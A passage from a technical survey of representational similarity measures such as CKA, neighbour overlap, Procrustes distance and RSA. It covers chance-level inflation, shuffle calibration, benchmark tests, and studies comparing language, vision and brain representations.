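where both ratios come from the n examples at hand. For the two random tables they are about 302 and 445, which gives 0.73 again. If the text encoding had a ratio of 50 and the activations had a ratio of 20, the chance score would be 0.06. The Gaussian formula can thus be far too pessimistic for a real model, and an analyst can check this from each view separately before comparing them.

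Noise raises the participation ratio because it adds some variance in every direction. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary CKA rose both when they added random noise to averaged activations and when they shuffled the pairing between texts.

Ordinary CKA scores can also be inflated when networks are compared with brain recordings. Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with people's brain responses to the same pictures, then shuffled the responses so that each was matched with the wrong picture. The correct order scored only slightly higher than the shuffled one for functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and the two scores were equal for magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields outside the head. Without the shuffled comparison, the ordinary CKA scores would have looked like evidence that the networks and the brain process images similarly.

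### The chance score of neighbour overlap

Neighbour overlap behaves differently because it uses only the identity of each example's nearest neighbours. If two views are unrelated, an example's k neighbours in one view are a random draw from the n − 1 other examples as far as the other view is concerned. Each of its k neighbours in the second view has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among them, so the two sets share k²/(n − 1) members on average. Dividing by k gives a chance score of

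k / (n − 1).

Gröger and colleagues prove this for independent random examples. It also holds for the average over all reorderings of any fixed dataset. The formula does not include width. The table below compares the chance scores for Gaussian views with 768 and 4,096 columns.

| Examples | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.101 |
| 500 | 0.73 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.010 |
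| 5,000 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| 50,000 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |

An analyst can choose k and keep it fixed across a study, but a model's developers set its width. This advantage disappears when k is large. With 500 examples and k = 250, unrelated views share half their neighbours by chance.

In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, the chance score for Procrustes similarity rose with width, much as it did for CKA. The score for RSA with ranked distances stayed near zero, because it is a correlation and can be negative as easily as positive. The average correlation from CCA peaked when the width was close to the number of examples, and PWCCA stayed near its maximum at larger widths.

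### Debiased CKA

Most of CKA's inflation comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. In a random view of width d, an example's inner product with itself is about d, while its inner product with another example is typically about √d in size. The Gram matrix of a wide random view is therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and any two such matrices resemble each other. For the Gaussian tables, CKA's numerator is nd₁d₂ on average, all of which comes from the n diagonal entries.

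The usual remedy is an unbiased estimator of HSIC, the unnormalised quantity behind CKA, which Song, Smola and colleagues published in its current form in 2012. It sets the diagonals to zero. If K̊ and L̊ are the resulting Gram matrices and 1 is a column of ones,

HSICᵤ = [tr(K̊L̊) + (1ᵀK̊1)(1ᵀL̊1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̊L̊1) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The first term sums the products of matching entries, as before. The other two terms handle the centring without reintroducing the diagonal. Debiased CKA uses this estimator in both the numerator and the denominator. The ratio is still slightly biased, since CKA has no unbiased estimator, but its average for unrelated views is close to zero at any width.

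Debiasing lowers CKA from 0.71 to 0.50 for the four answers in the earlier worked example. With the subject column stretched, CKA stays at 1.00, and with the correctness column stretched, debiasing lowers it from 0.01 to −0.49. Debiased CKA can be negative because the estimator subtracts the similarity expected by chance. Two unrelated columns of four numbers have an average squared correlation of 1/3, but the text score and the correctness column have a correlation of exactly 0, which is below the chance level. Debiasing changes CKA this much only in very small samples.

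In Murphy and colleagues' tests, debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data. For correctly matched recordings, it was slightly positive for functional MRI and zero for magnetoencephalography. They recommend using debiased CKA with random and shuffled controls when comparing views of different widths.

Chun and colleagues agree that debiased CKA removes false similarity between unrelated views, but they dispute that this makes it independent of width. Neuroscientists record from a small sample of the neurons in a brain region. If they want to know how similar the whole regions are, debiased CKA gives too low an answer, because sampling columns adds random variation to each view's similarity with itself and so inflates the denominator. When all columns have equal variance, the score shrinks by a factor of about

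1 / √((1 + (γ_X − 1)/d₁)(1 + (γ_Y − 1)/d₂)),

where the participation ratios now describe the full regions. For two identical regions with a ratio of 300 and a sample of 200 neurons from each, debiased CKA comes to 0.40, although the true value is 1. Chun and colleagues' own estimator also leaves out products in which the same neuron appears twice, and it recovers a value close to 1. They confirmed this with recordings from two monkeys. When they split the electrodes within one brain region into two sets, which should give a CKA of about 1, their estimator came close even with few electrodes, while the ordinary and debiased versions fell well short.

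In language-model studies, this further correction matters if the analyst keeps a random subset of a layer's columns to save memory but wants to draw conclusions about the full layer. If the analyst uses all the columns, say 4,096 of them, ordinary debiased CKA is appropriate.

### Calibration by shuffling

Debiasing works only for measures with a known correction, and neighbour overlap has none. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure for any measure with a known maximum:

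1. Compute the score for the correctly matched rows.
2. Shuffle the rows of one view and compute the score again, and repeat this K times. They recommend at least 200 shuffles.
3. Put the original score and the K shuffled scores in ascending order, and take the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold τ. They use α = 0.05.
4. Rescale the original score s to max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0), for a measure whose maximum is 1.

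With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of 201 values. Suppose two wide views have a CKA of 0.80 and a τ of 0.74. Their calibrated score is 0.06/0.26, or 0.23. If two other views, which vary in fewer directions, have a CKA of 0.60 and a τ of 0.10, their calibrated score is 0.50/0.90, or 0.56. The second pair is further above chance despite its lower CKA.

The procedure also gives a p-value, which is the share of all K + 1 scores, including the original, that are at least as high as the original. If none of the 200 shuffled scores is as high as the original, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

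The test has little power on small samples. In the example with four answers, shuffling makes the text score match the subject column, the correctness column or the product of the two, with equal probability. The CKA is 0.71 for either column and 0 for the product. Two-thirds of shuffles therefore give the original score, and the calibrated score is 0, even though the text score is identical to the subject column.

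Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with 128 to 4,096 examples and 128 to 2,048 columns. When the views were independent, raw scores rose with the ratio of columns to examples, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. No more than about 5% of unrelated pairs scored above zero, as intended. When the views shared a signal, the procedure detected it much more often as the signal grew stronger. They also added increasing amounts of noise to a shared signal. Raw CKA levelled off at about 0.4 to 0.6 when the signal was no longer detectable, while calibrated CKA fell to near zero. The results were similar for normally distributed noise and for noise with more extreme values.

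They also compared calibrated CKA with debiased CKA on artificial data with 1,024 examples and found close agreement, which is reassuring because the two methods remove the bias in different ways. Shuffling doesn't take much more computation, since the Gram matrices only need to be reordered. With 200 shuffles, it took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on a graphics card from 2017.

### Picking the best layer

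Analysts often don't know in advance where two models will be most similar, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Even if the models are unrelated, the highest of many chance scores will exceed the average one, and deeper models provide more chances. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum over M comparisons is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M),

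where μ is the average chance score, σ describes how widely chance scores vary, and C is a constant. The bound holds even when neighbouring layers are alike, although such layers make the inflation smaller in practice.

Comparing one encoding of written reasoning with 32 layers of activations raises the chance of a false positive. If the layers were independent and the text were unrelated to all of them, the probability that at least one layer would pass a 5% test is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Real layers are far from independent, so the true probability would be lower, but still above 5%.

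When an analyst reports the highest score across layers, the threshold should come from the highest scores in shuffled data. For each shuffle, the analyst reorders every layer in the same way, recomputes all the scores and keeps the maximum. Calibrating each layer separately and then choosing the highest result doesn't correct for the choice among layers. Gröger and colleagues tested this with two artificial models made of independent random layers. The raw maximum and the maximum of separately calibrated scores were both higher with 128 layers per model than with 2, while the maximum calibrated with shared shuffles stayed stable.

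### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Width and depth matter for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who know the world only through shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and better models recover more of the world behind them. One proposed reason for the convergence is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so models trained on more tasks have less room to differ.

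Their evidence includes a comparison of language models with vision models, which process images. Each row paired a picture from Wikipedia, given to the vision model, with its caption, given to the language model. Language models that were better at predicting text had a higher neighbour overlap with vision models. Since more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, the trend could in principle be an artefact of size.

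Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,024 pictures and captions on 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 12 language models from three families and vision models from five. Model width ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of examples. For each pair, they took the highest score over all layers and calibrated that maximum. They then measured how strongly the scores correlated with the language model's capability.

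| Measure | Correlation with capability, before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

They conclude that the evidence for convergence in overall arrangement largely disappears, while the evidence for convergence in close neighbours remains. They therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhood relationships. The result does not undermine Huh and colleagues' main finding, which relied on neighbour overlap. A comparison of video models with language models showed a similar difference between overall arrangement and close neighbours.

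The correlations measure whether similarity grows with capability, but not how much similarity there is. All 204 pairs had a p-value below 0.05 for both CKA and neighbour overlap, so the overall arrangements of pictures and captions are related in every pair, even though calibration weakens the growth in CKA with capability.

How much of that growth remains is less certain than the summary suggests. The correlation is a moderate 0.45 for one score and about zero for debiased CKA, although both scores are supposed to be free of the effects of width and depth. The correlations are also based on only 12 language models, many from the same families, so a few models could shift them considerably.

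Gröger and colleagues argue that models agree on which examples are close but not on how close they are. They base this on RBF CKA with a very narrow bandwidth, where raw scores were near 1 and calibrated scores near 0. But nearly any two views score close to 1 at such a bandwidth, so the test might miss distances that the models share.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that alignment still grows with capability in newer language models, as long as the captions are clean and informative. Other researchers had questioned whether it does.

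### What a score above chance rules out

A positive calibrated score is evidence that two views are related in some way. That is less informative for a single model's written reasoning and activations than for a vision model and a language model trained separately, because the activations help produce the text and both depend on the question. If both views separate arithmetic from geography, shuffling will destroy that correspondence and the calibrated score will be positive, even if the views have nothing in common within arithmetic, such as which sums they mark as wrong.

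The size of a calibrated score is also hard to interpret because, as Gröger and colleagues acknowledge, similarity has no true scale to check against. A score of 0.23 means that the raw score lies 23% of the way from the threshold to the maximum, not that the views share 23% of their information.

Shuffling also assumes that the rows are exchangeable, meaning that if the views were unrelated, any matching of rows would be as likely as any other. The assumption is reasonable for 500 unrelated questions with one row each. It fails when many rows are tokens or reasoning steps from the same answer, since those rows resemble one another in both views.

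Shuffling individual rows can make the calibrated score far too high when rows are related. As an extreme case, suppose 500 rows come from 10 answers with 50 steps each, all steps within an answer have identical vectors, and the two views are wide and otherwise unrelated. With only 10 distinct examples, the measured CKA is close to 1. The participation ratio of each view is about 9, so shuffling individual rows gives an average chance score of 9/499, or about 0.02. The calibrated score is then close to 1, even though the views share only which steps belong together. Shuffling whole answers instead gives a chance score of about 9/9, or 1, so the measured CKA is correctly no evidence of a relationship. When rows are related, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles of this kind, which move whole groups or reorder rows only within them.

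## Tests with a known answer: altered representations and benchmarks

A calibrated score can show that two views are related without showing that the measure responds to the differences an analyst cares about. To check whether it does, researchers construct cases where they already know the right answer and test the measure on them. Some train several networks that ought to be similar. Others alter one representation, measure how the alteration affects performance, and compare the altered version with the original. CKA looked almost perfect in an influential 2019 test of this kind, but later tests revealed serious weaknesses in CKA and its rivals.

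### Matching layers across networks

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image-recognition network that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the one at the same depth. With nine layers to choose from, guessing would be right about 11% of the time. They repeated the test on ten transformer translation models, each with 12 sublayers, using 75,804 tokens as rows.

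| Measure | Correct layer, image networks (%) | Correct sublayer, transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA (σ = 0.4 × median distance) | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF CKA (σ = 0.2 × median distance) | 80.6 | 76.2 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| CCA (squared correlations) | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA (squared correlations) | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |

On image networks, measures in the CCA family did little better than guessing. HSIC, which is CKA without the normalization, found the right layer only 22.2% of the time, so the normalization matters a great deal.

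The second column is far less favourable to linear CKA. It describes vectors taken after the model adds each sublayer's output to its input. Kornblith and colleagues also took vectors at three other points in the sublayer, and squared CCA beat linear CKA at two of them. CCA probably did better here partly because rows far outnumbered columns, which protects it from the overfitting described earlier. The 2019 result gives little support for choosing CKA over CCA for transformers with plenty of rows, although it is often cited as a general case for CKA.

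### Deleting components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a representation can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). They tested linear CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance on a 12-layer version of BERT, an early transformer for text, with 768 columns per layer.

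PWCCA failed the first specificity check because it placed layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of a second, differently initialised model than from any other layer of the first model. CKA could distinguish the matching layer from layers three away, while Procrustes distance needed a gap of four or five layers.

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They called a change detectable once the distance between the altered and original representations exceeded the usual distance between those of two differently initialised models. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

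| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA therefore detected a change only when about 23 of the 768 components were left and the probe had lost most of its advantage over guessing.

The weights in CKA's formula explain this. In the view described earlier, one direction has a variance of 100 and a hundred others each have a variance of 1. Deleting those hundred removes half the total variance, but the CKA between the original and what remains is still 0.995, or 100 / √(100² + 100). The Procrustes distance between them, with both matrices scaled to length 1, is 0.77 on a range from 0 to 1.41. The Procrustes distance weights matching components by their standard deviations, while CKA weights them by their variances.

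Ding and colleagues then turned both checks into a general procedure. They collected many representations, took the most accurate one as a reference, and computed how far every other representation was from it, both in accuracy and by each measure. A good measure should rank the representations in roughly the same order as the accuracy gaps. The table gives the rank correlations for text models.

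| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Starting weights and layer | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Starting weights and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
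| Random seeds in both training stages | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random seeds in both training stages | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was always the best measure or close to it, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a basis for better measures. None of the three measures did well on the last two rows, which concern unfamiliar kinds of sentence.

The results in the fourth row also undermine the premise of the layer-matching test. All 100 models in that row came from the same pretrained BERT and did about equally well on familiar data, but their accuracy on the misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Some seemingly harmless variation between seeds is therefore a real difference in behaviour, which PWCCA and Procrustes distance tracked better than CKA did.

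### Moving part of the data

CKA can also report a large change where a classifier would find none. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copied a set of centred vectors X and moved some of the copies a distance c in a single direction. They prove that as c grows, the linear CKA between X and the altered copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/L² × √γ,

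where ρ is the share of examples that stayed in place, m is the average of those examples in X, L² is the average squared length of all the vectors in X, and γ is the participation ratio of X.

The formula holds because, once the shift is very large, nearly all the variation in the altered copy is between the examples that moved and those that did not. CKA then depends on how much of the variation in X follows the same division, and usually little of it does.

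In one experiment, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with centres 1.1 apart, and moved the second cube away without changing the arrangement of points within either cube. CKA quickly fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. In another experiment, they took activations from an image network's last layer before the output and moved those for a whole class of pictures without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of both versions correctly.

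They also retrained a network to reach CKA scores they chose while keeping its outputs much the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% at first, 85.5% after they made all its layers look alike, and 85.4% after they made them look as different as possible. They even made the grid of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a sword. In the network whose layers looked alike, part of one class had moved far away from everything else, although the training objective didn't require this.

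How much this counts against CKA is debatable. Moving a cube dozens of widths away changes the overall arrangement, which is what CKA is supposed to measure. Davari and colleagues also say that some of these alterations may not occur in many applications. But the experiments show that CKA can't be treated as a measure of what a network can do.

### A few large vectors

When a single example of typical length moves far enough, the formula above becomes √γ / (n − 1). For 500 answers and a participation ratio of 20, that is 0.009, no higher than the average chance score for a view dominated by one direction, so moving one answer can make two otherwise identical views look unrelated.

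An example's inner product with itself grows with the square of its length, and CKA's denominator squares that inner product, so the example's influence on CKA grows with the fourth power of its length. Suppose two unrelated views of 500 answers each spread their variance evenly over 20 directions. Their average CKA is 0.04. If one answer's vector is 20 times the typical length in both views, the square of its inner product with itself is 160,000 times the typical value. The squares of all the other entries in the Gram matrix add up to about 32,000 times that typical value, so CKA rises to 0.84.

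Something similar happens in real networks. In very wide or deep image networks, long runs of consecutive layers have a CKA close to 1 with one another. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced these blocks to a small group of pictures with very large activations, called dominant datapoints. These pictures had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in a network identical except for its starting weights. Leaving out the 10% most dominant pictures removed the blocks in all three networks they examined, and in one of these, leaving out 1% was enough.

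An analyst who can't retrain the model can use several remedies. The table shows some of them applied to the invented views, where all the long vectors are 20 times the typical length.

| Remedy | Unrelated views, one long vector in both | Unrelated views, two long vectors with a shared direction in each | Identical views, one vector lengthened in one view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
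| Debiased CKA | about 0 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Scale every vector to the same length | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Remove the long vectors | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Debiasing discards the diagonal of the Gram matrix, so it works well when a single example is an outlier in both views. If two outliers point the same way, their inner product with each other is also large, and debiasing keeps it. This is consistent with the evidence from image networks, where Nguyen and colleagues used a debiased estimator throughout and still found the blocks. Debiased CKA also still weights high-variance components heavily. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), debiased CKA scored higher than RSA in a high-level visual region and lower in early visual areas, although the two measures correlated at 0.91 across regions.

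Scaling every vector to the same length works perfectly in the table but less well on real data. Nguyen and colleagues tried a cosine kernel, which has this effect, and it remained sensitive to the dominant pictures, as did RBF kernels. One reason is that the activations of dominant pictures are long and also point in similar directions. If 50 of the 500 answers shared a direction in each of the invented views, CKA would be about 0.17 even after scaling.

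A narrow RBF bandwidth is another option. With σ set to 0.2 times the median distance, the score did not change when Davari and colleagues moved the cube. But this bandwidth did worse than wider ones at matching layers, and it needs more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) used 30,000 images per sample for the narrow bandwidth and 10,000 for linear CKA, yet the narrow-bandwidth scores still varied slightly more.

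Removing the dominant examples is the most reliable of these remedies, and it also shows how much of the score depended on them, but someone must decide how many to remove. Nguyen and colleagues also eliminated the blocks by penalising, during training, any layer whose first component explained more than 20% of the variance. This did not reduce accuracy, but it produces a different model. They used networks that were large relative to the training data, and they leave open how far the findings apply to language models.

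### The ReSi benchmark

Each of these studies chose its own tests and a handful of measures. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, compared 24 measures on 14 network architectures for graphs, language and images. The language models were BERT, a smaller relative called ALBERT, and SmolLM2-1.7B, which generates text. There are six tests:

- **Accuracy:** whether pairs of models that are less similar differ more in accuracy.
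- **Outputs:** whether they differ more in their individual predictions.
- **Random labels:** whether a measure separates models trained on true labels from models trained on partly or wholly random ones.
- **Shortcuts:** whether it separates models according to how reliable a planted clue to the answer was in their training data.
- **Augmentation:** whether it separates models by how heavily their training data had been altered.
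- **Layer order:** whether similarity within a model falls as layers get further apart.

Across all the tests, linear CKA ranked first on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. The next table shows results for BERT on film reviews. The accuracy, output and layer-order columns are rank correlations. The other three are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation. With five groups of five models, an uninformative measure would score about 0.17. Jaccard similarity, which is related to neighbour overlap, is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both views.

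| Measure | Accuracy | Outputs | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes, scaled to length 1 | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes, unscaled | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
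| Jaccard similarity | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

Ranking first on language therefore means only that a measure did better than the others. For these models, CKA is unrelated to differences in accuracy and is poor at separating models by their use of a shortcut, which Jaccard similarity does much better. PWCCA orders the layers perfectly but does badly at everything else, so a measure that passes a layer test may still be useless for other purposes. The two Procrustes rows differ only in whether the matrices are scaled to length 1, which changes the random-label score from 0.86 to 0.49.

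Apart from the layer-order test, ReSi covers only the last hidden layer of each network, and all its models are classifiers. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that two models with identical behaviour could still work differently inside, in which case the benchmark's expected answer would be wrong.

### Features that share neurons

Neural networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. As a result, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Two networks can have the same features but spread them differently across their neurons, which lowers their similarity scores.

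Suppose two networks each represent three features in two columns, and each of three questions activates a different feature. Both networks give the first feature the direction (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). The third feature's direction is (0.96, 0.28) in one network, close to the first feature's, and (0.28, 0.96) in the other, close to the second's. The CKA between the networks is 0.54, even though a linear classifier can identify the active feature exactly from either one. The CKA would be 1 if each network had a separate column for each feature.

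*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) tested this with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations in more columns, few of which are active at a time. In small artificial models, replacing the neurons with these columns typically raised scores based on matching neurons. Linear regression scores also rose when the study compared image networks with one another and with brain recordings. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) extends the argument to RSA and CKA, whose scores fall as networks pack more features into fewer neurons. The extra columns can also inflate CKA by chance, so any gain needs to be compared with a shuffled baseline.

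### Text encodings and activations

None of these tests compared a text encoder with a language model's activations, and some of the failures matter less for that comparison. A text encoding has no corresponding layer in the model, so failures to match layers are not relevant. Nobody is likely to have trained the model to produce a particular CKA score, either.

Large vectors are a more practical concern because they can lower the score. Many text encoders scale their output to a fixed length, while activations can vary widely in length, so outliers often appear only in the activations. This is especially likely when each row represents a single token, because each text may contribute one of the very large first-position vectors mentioned earlier. An analyst can report the score with all vectors, without the longest 1%, and without the longest 10%. Superposition probably lowers the score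 too, since nothing makes a text encoder pack its features the way the language model does. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that the activations contain anything the text lacks.

CKA's insensitivity to small components is its most serious failure for fusion, because the signal that an answer is wrong may occupy only a few low-variance directions. Analysts can test for this on their own data by training a probe for wrong answers, removing the direction it uses from the activations, confirming that detection gets worse, and recomputing the similarity to the text. In the view with one direction of variance 100 and a hundred of variance 1, removing one of the hundred leaves a CKA of 0.99995 with the original. The CKA with any text encoding therefore changes by at most 0.01, even if the removed direction held all the information about errors that the activations could add to the text.

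## Observations across trained models: broad groups and close neighbours

In most collections of examples, the few large directions that dominate CKA separate broad groups, such as arithmetic and geography. Two views that separate the same groups can therefore score close to 1, even if they arrange the examples within each group quite differently. Neighbour overlap depends on which examples are closest to each other, and depends little on how the groups lie relative to one another. Four studies from 2026 compared trained models using both measures, and their conclusions partly conflict.

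### Two topics of fifty items

Suppose that 100 items fall into two topics of 50. Each view has one column that is 1 for the first topic and −1 for the second, plus 20 uncorrelated columns for differences within topics, which average zero in each topic. The views agree on the topic column, but their arrangements within topics are unrelated. Let r be the total variance of the 20 columns, divided evenly among them and equal in both topics. The average CKA is then

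(1 + r²/98) / (1 + r²/20).

The 1s come from the topic column. The term r²/20 comes from comparing each view's other columns with themselves, and the smaller term, r²/98, is the similarity between unrelated arrangements that arises by chance. CKA approaches 1 as the spread within topics shrinks. It is 0.87 when r is 2, 0.96 when r is 1 and 0.9996 when r is 0.1.

With topics this far apart, an item's 10 nearest neighbours all come from the 49 other items in its topic. The expected overlap is therefore the chance score within a topic, 10/49 or about 0.20, however tight the topics become.

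Shuffling all the rows gives a chance score of 10/99, or about 0.10. The measured overlap is twice that and would be highly significant in a permutation test, even though the views agree only about topics and not about close neighbours. Shuffling rows separately within each topic gives an average of 10/49, or about 0.20, which matches the measured overlap. CKA shows the same pattern. When r is 1, shuffling all rows gives an average of 0.04, while shuffling within topics gives 0.96, the same as the score for the original matching.

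Shuffling within groups therefore tests a narrower claim, that the views are related beyond the group labels. The analyst needs to choose labels in advance and make them fine enough. If "arithmetic" contains sums about books and sums about money, shuffling within arithmetic can still show a relation just because both views separate those two kinds.

The opposite pattern is also possible. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, simulated 20 points in five classes. When they kept the arrangement within each class but moved the class centres, RSA was 0.14 over all pairs and 1.00 over close neighbours. When they kept the centres and permuted the points within each class, RSA was 0.93 over all pairs and −0.16 over nearest neighbours.

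### Restricting the examples to one group

*Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026) argues that CKA mixes agreement on categories with agreement on individual images, and that categories dominate whenever the images span many of them. To see why, write a view as X = M + W, where each row of M is the average of that image's category and W holds the deviations. The centred Gram matrix is

H(MMᵀ + MWᵀ + WMᵀ + WWᵀ)H.

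When the categories are well separated, the first term is by far the largest. If all the images come from one category, every row of M is the same, so centring removes M and only HWWᵀH remains.

The evidence comes from a competition run by Re-Align (2026), a workshop on representational alignment. Entrants were asked to find either the 1,000 images on which vision models differ most or the 20 models that are most alike, as measured by CKA. The winning images all showed dogs or their wild relatives. Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes how the entrants started from 6,250 such images and used 25 models to search for the 1,000 with the lowest average CKA. Across the full pool of about 141 models, the average CKA on the selected images was 0.446.

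That is a low score for competent image classifiers, but the search was designed to produce a low score. The entrants didn't run the same search on mixed categories, so it is unclear how much of the reduction comes from using only dogs. Using only dogs also doesn't remove categories entirely, although *Dogs aren't Cars* claims it does. The pictures cover 118 breeds and 7 wild species, each with its own label in ImageNet, the photo collection many of these models were trained on.

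In the other half of the competition, the best set the entrants found consisted mostly of small convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from neighbouring patches, although they had expected vision transformers to be the most alike. Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* reports a mean CKA of 0.759 for this set, compared with 0.556 for the competition's baseline. On two sets of trial images, the mostly convolutional set scored 0.675 and 0.649, while a set of transformers scored 0.493 and 0.392.

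*Dogs aren't Cars* concludes that small networks lack the capacity to develop distinctive representations and so rely on the categories that any classifier needs. But the entrants' set of larger convolutional networks reached 0.736, almost as high. A rival entry, Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, reached 0.729 with a set of mainly related convolutional networks and attributes this to their shared architecture. Separating the two explanations would require comparing small transformers with small convolutional networks.

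Earlier work supports the general warning about stimuli. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, 2024) showed that RSA scores can be high between systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways if the images contain confounds.

Wu and Khosla's results on text are harder to reconcile with *Dogs aren't Cars*. They generated 150 groups of 50 sentences for each of five kinds of likeness, then measured RSA between language models within each group. They compared this with RSA across 150 sentences, each from a different group.

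| What the sentences in a group share | Mean RSA |
|---|---|
| Different groups (comparison) | 0.48 |
| Underlying task or correct response | 0.52 |
| Meaning | 0.50 |
| Discourse context | 0.46 |
| Relations, with different people or things | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form | 0.33 |

Only a shared grammatical form lowered RSA much, so removing broad differences in meaning doesn't always expose disagreement. One reason may be that the remaining sentences still differ in obvious ways, such as wording and length, on which any two language models might agree. These sentences also were not selected to minimise agreement. The measure differs too, because RSA here ranks the distances separately within each group, so small differences between paraphrases count as much as large differences between unrelated sentences.

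### Which differences in meaning matter

Agreement between models can also depend on features of the text that have little to do with its meaning. To test this, Wu and Khosla kept the first model's distances between intact sentences. In the second model, they measured the distance from each intact sentence to altered versions of the others, using 750 pairs for each kind of change. RSA should fall if an alteration changes something that the shared arrangement depends on.

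Changing the logic of a sentence, for example from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", reduced RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom, for example from "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", hardly changed it. Neither did reversing the order of two sentences or rearranging embedded clauses.

The contrast partly reflects wording, since the swap keeps every word while the change of logic replaces "nobody". Averaging over tokens may also blur the word order that the swap changes. Wu and Khosla acknowledge that their alterations can change several properties at once. But they found that the effect of changing the logic grew through the middle layers, which suggests that vocabulary isn't the only cause.

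In a separate test, one model received altered sentences while the other received the originals. Paraphrasing lowered RSA from 0.47 to 0.44, but scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. When both models received shuffled lists of invented words, RSA was still 0.31, so some of the agreement between language models does not require meaningful text.

This matters for error detection because a wrong reasoning step can use nearly the same words as a right one. Two views may have a high similarity score even if neither distinguishes the wrong step from the right one.

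### Comparing near and distant pairs

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in more than scale, so a gap between their scores doesn't show that models' representations are less alike for close neighbours than for broad groups. Wu and Khosla tried to avoid this problem by using one measure throughout. They ranked all pairwise distances in each model and kept only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's k nearest neighbours in either model. They then correlated the original ranks of the remaining pairs between the two models.

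For 16 language models and two samples of 10,000 web sentences, the correlation was about 0.10 with k at 50 sentences, 0.31 with k at 2,000, and 0.53 over all pairs. The study concludes that models share a broad arrangement of sentences but differ substantially in close neighbourhoods.

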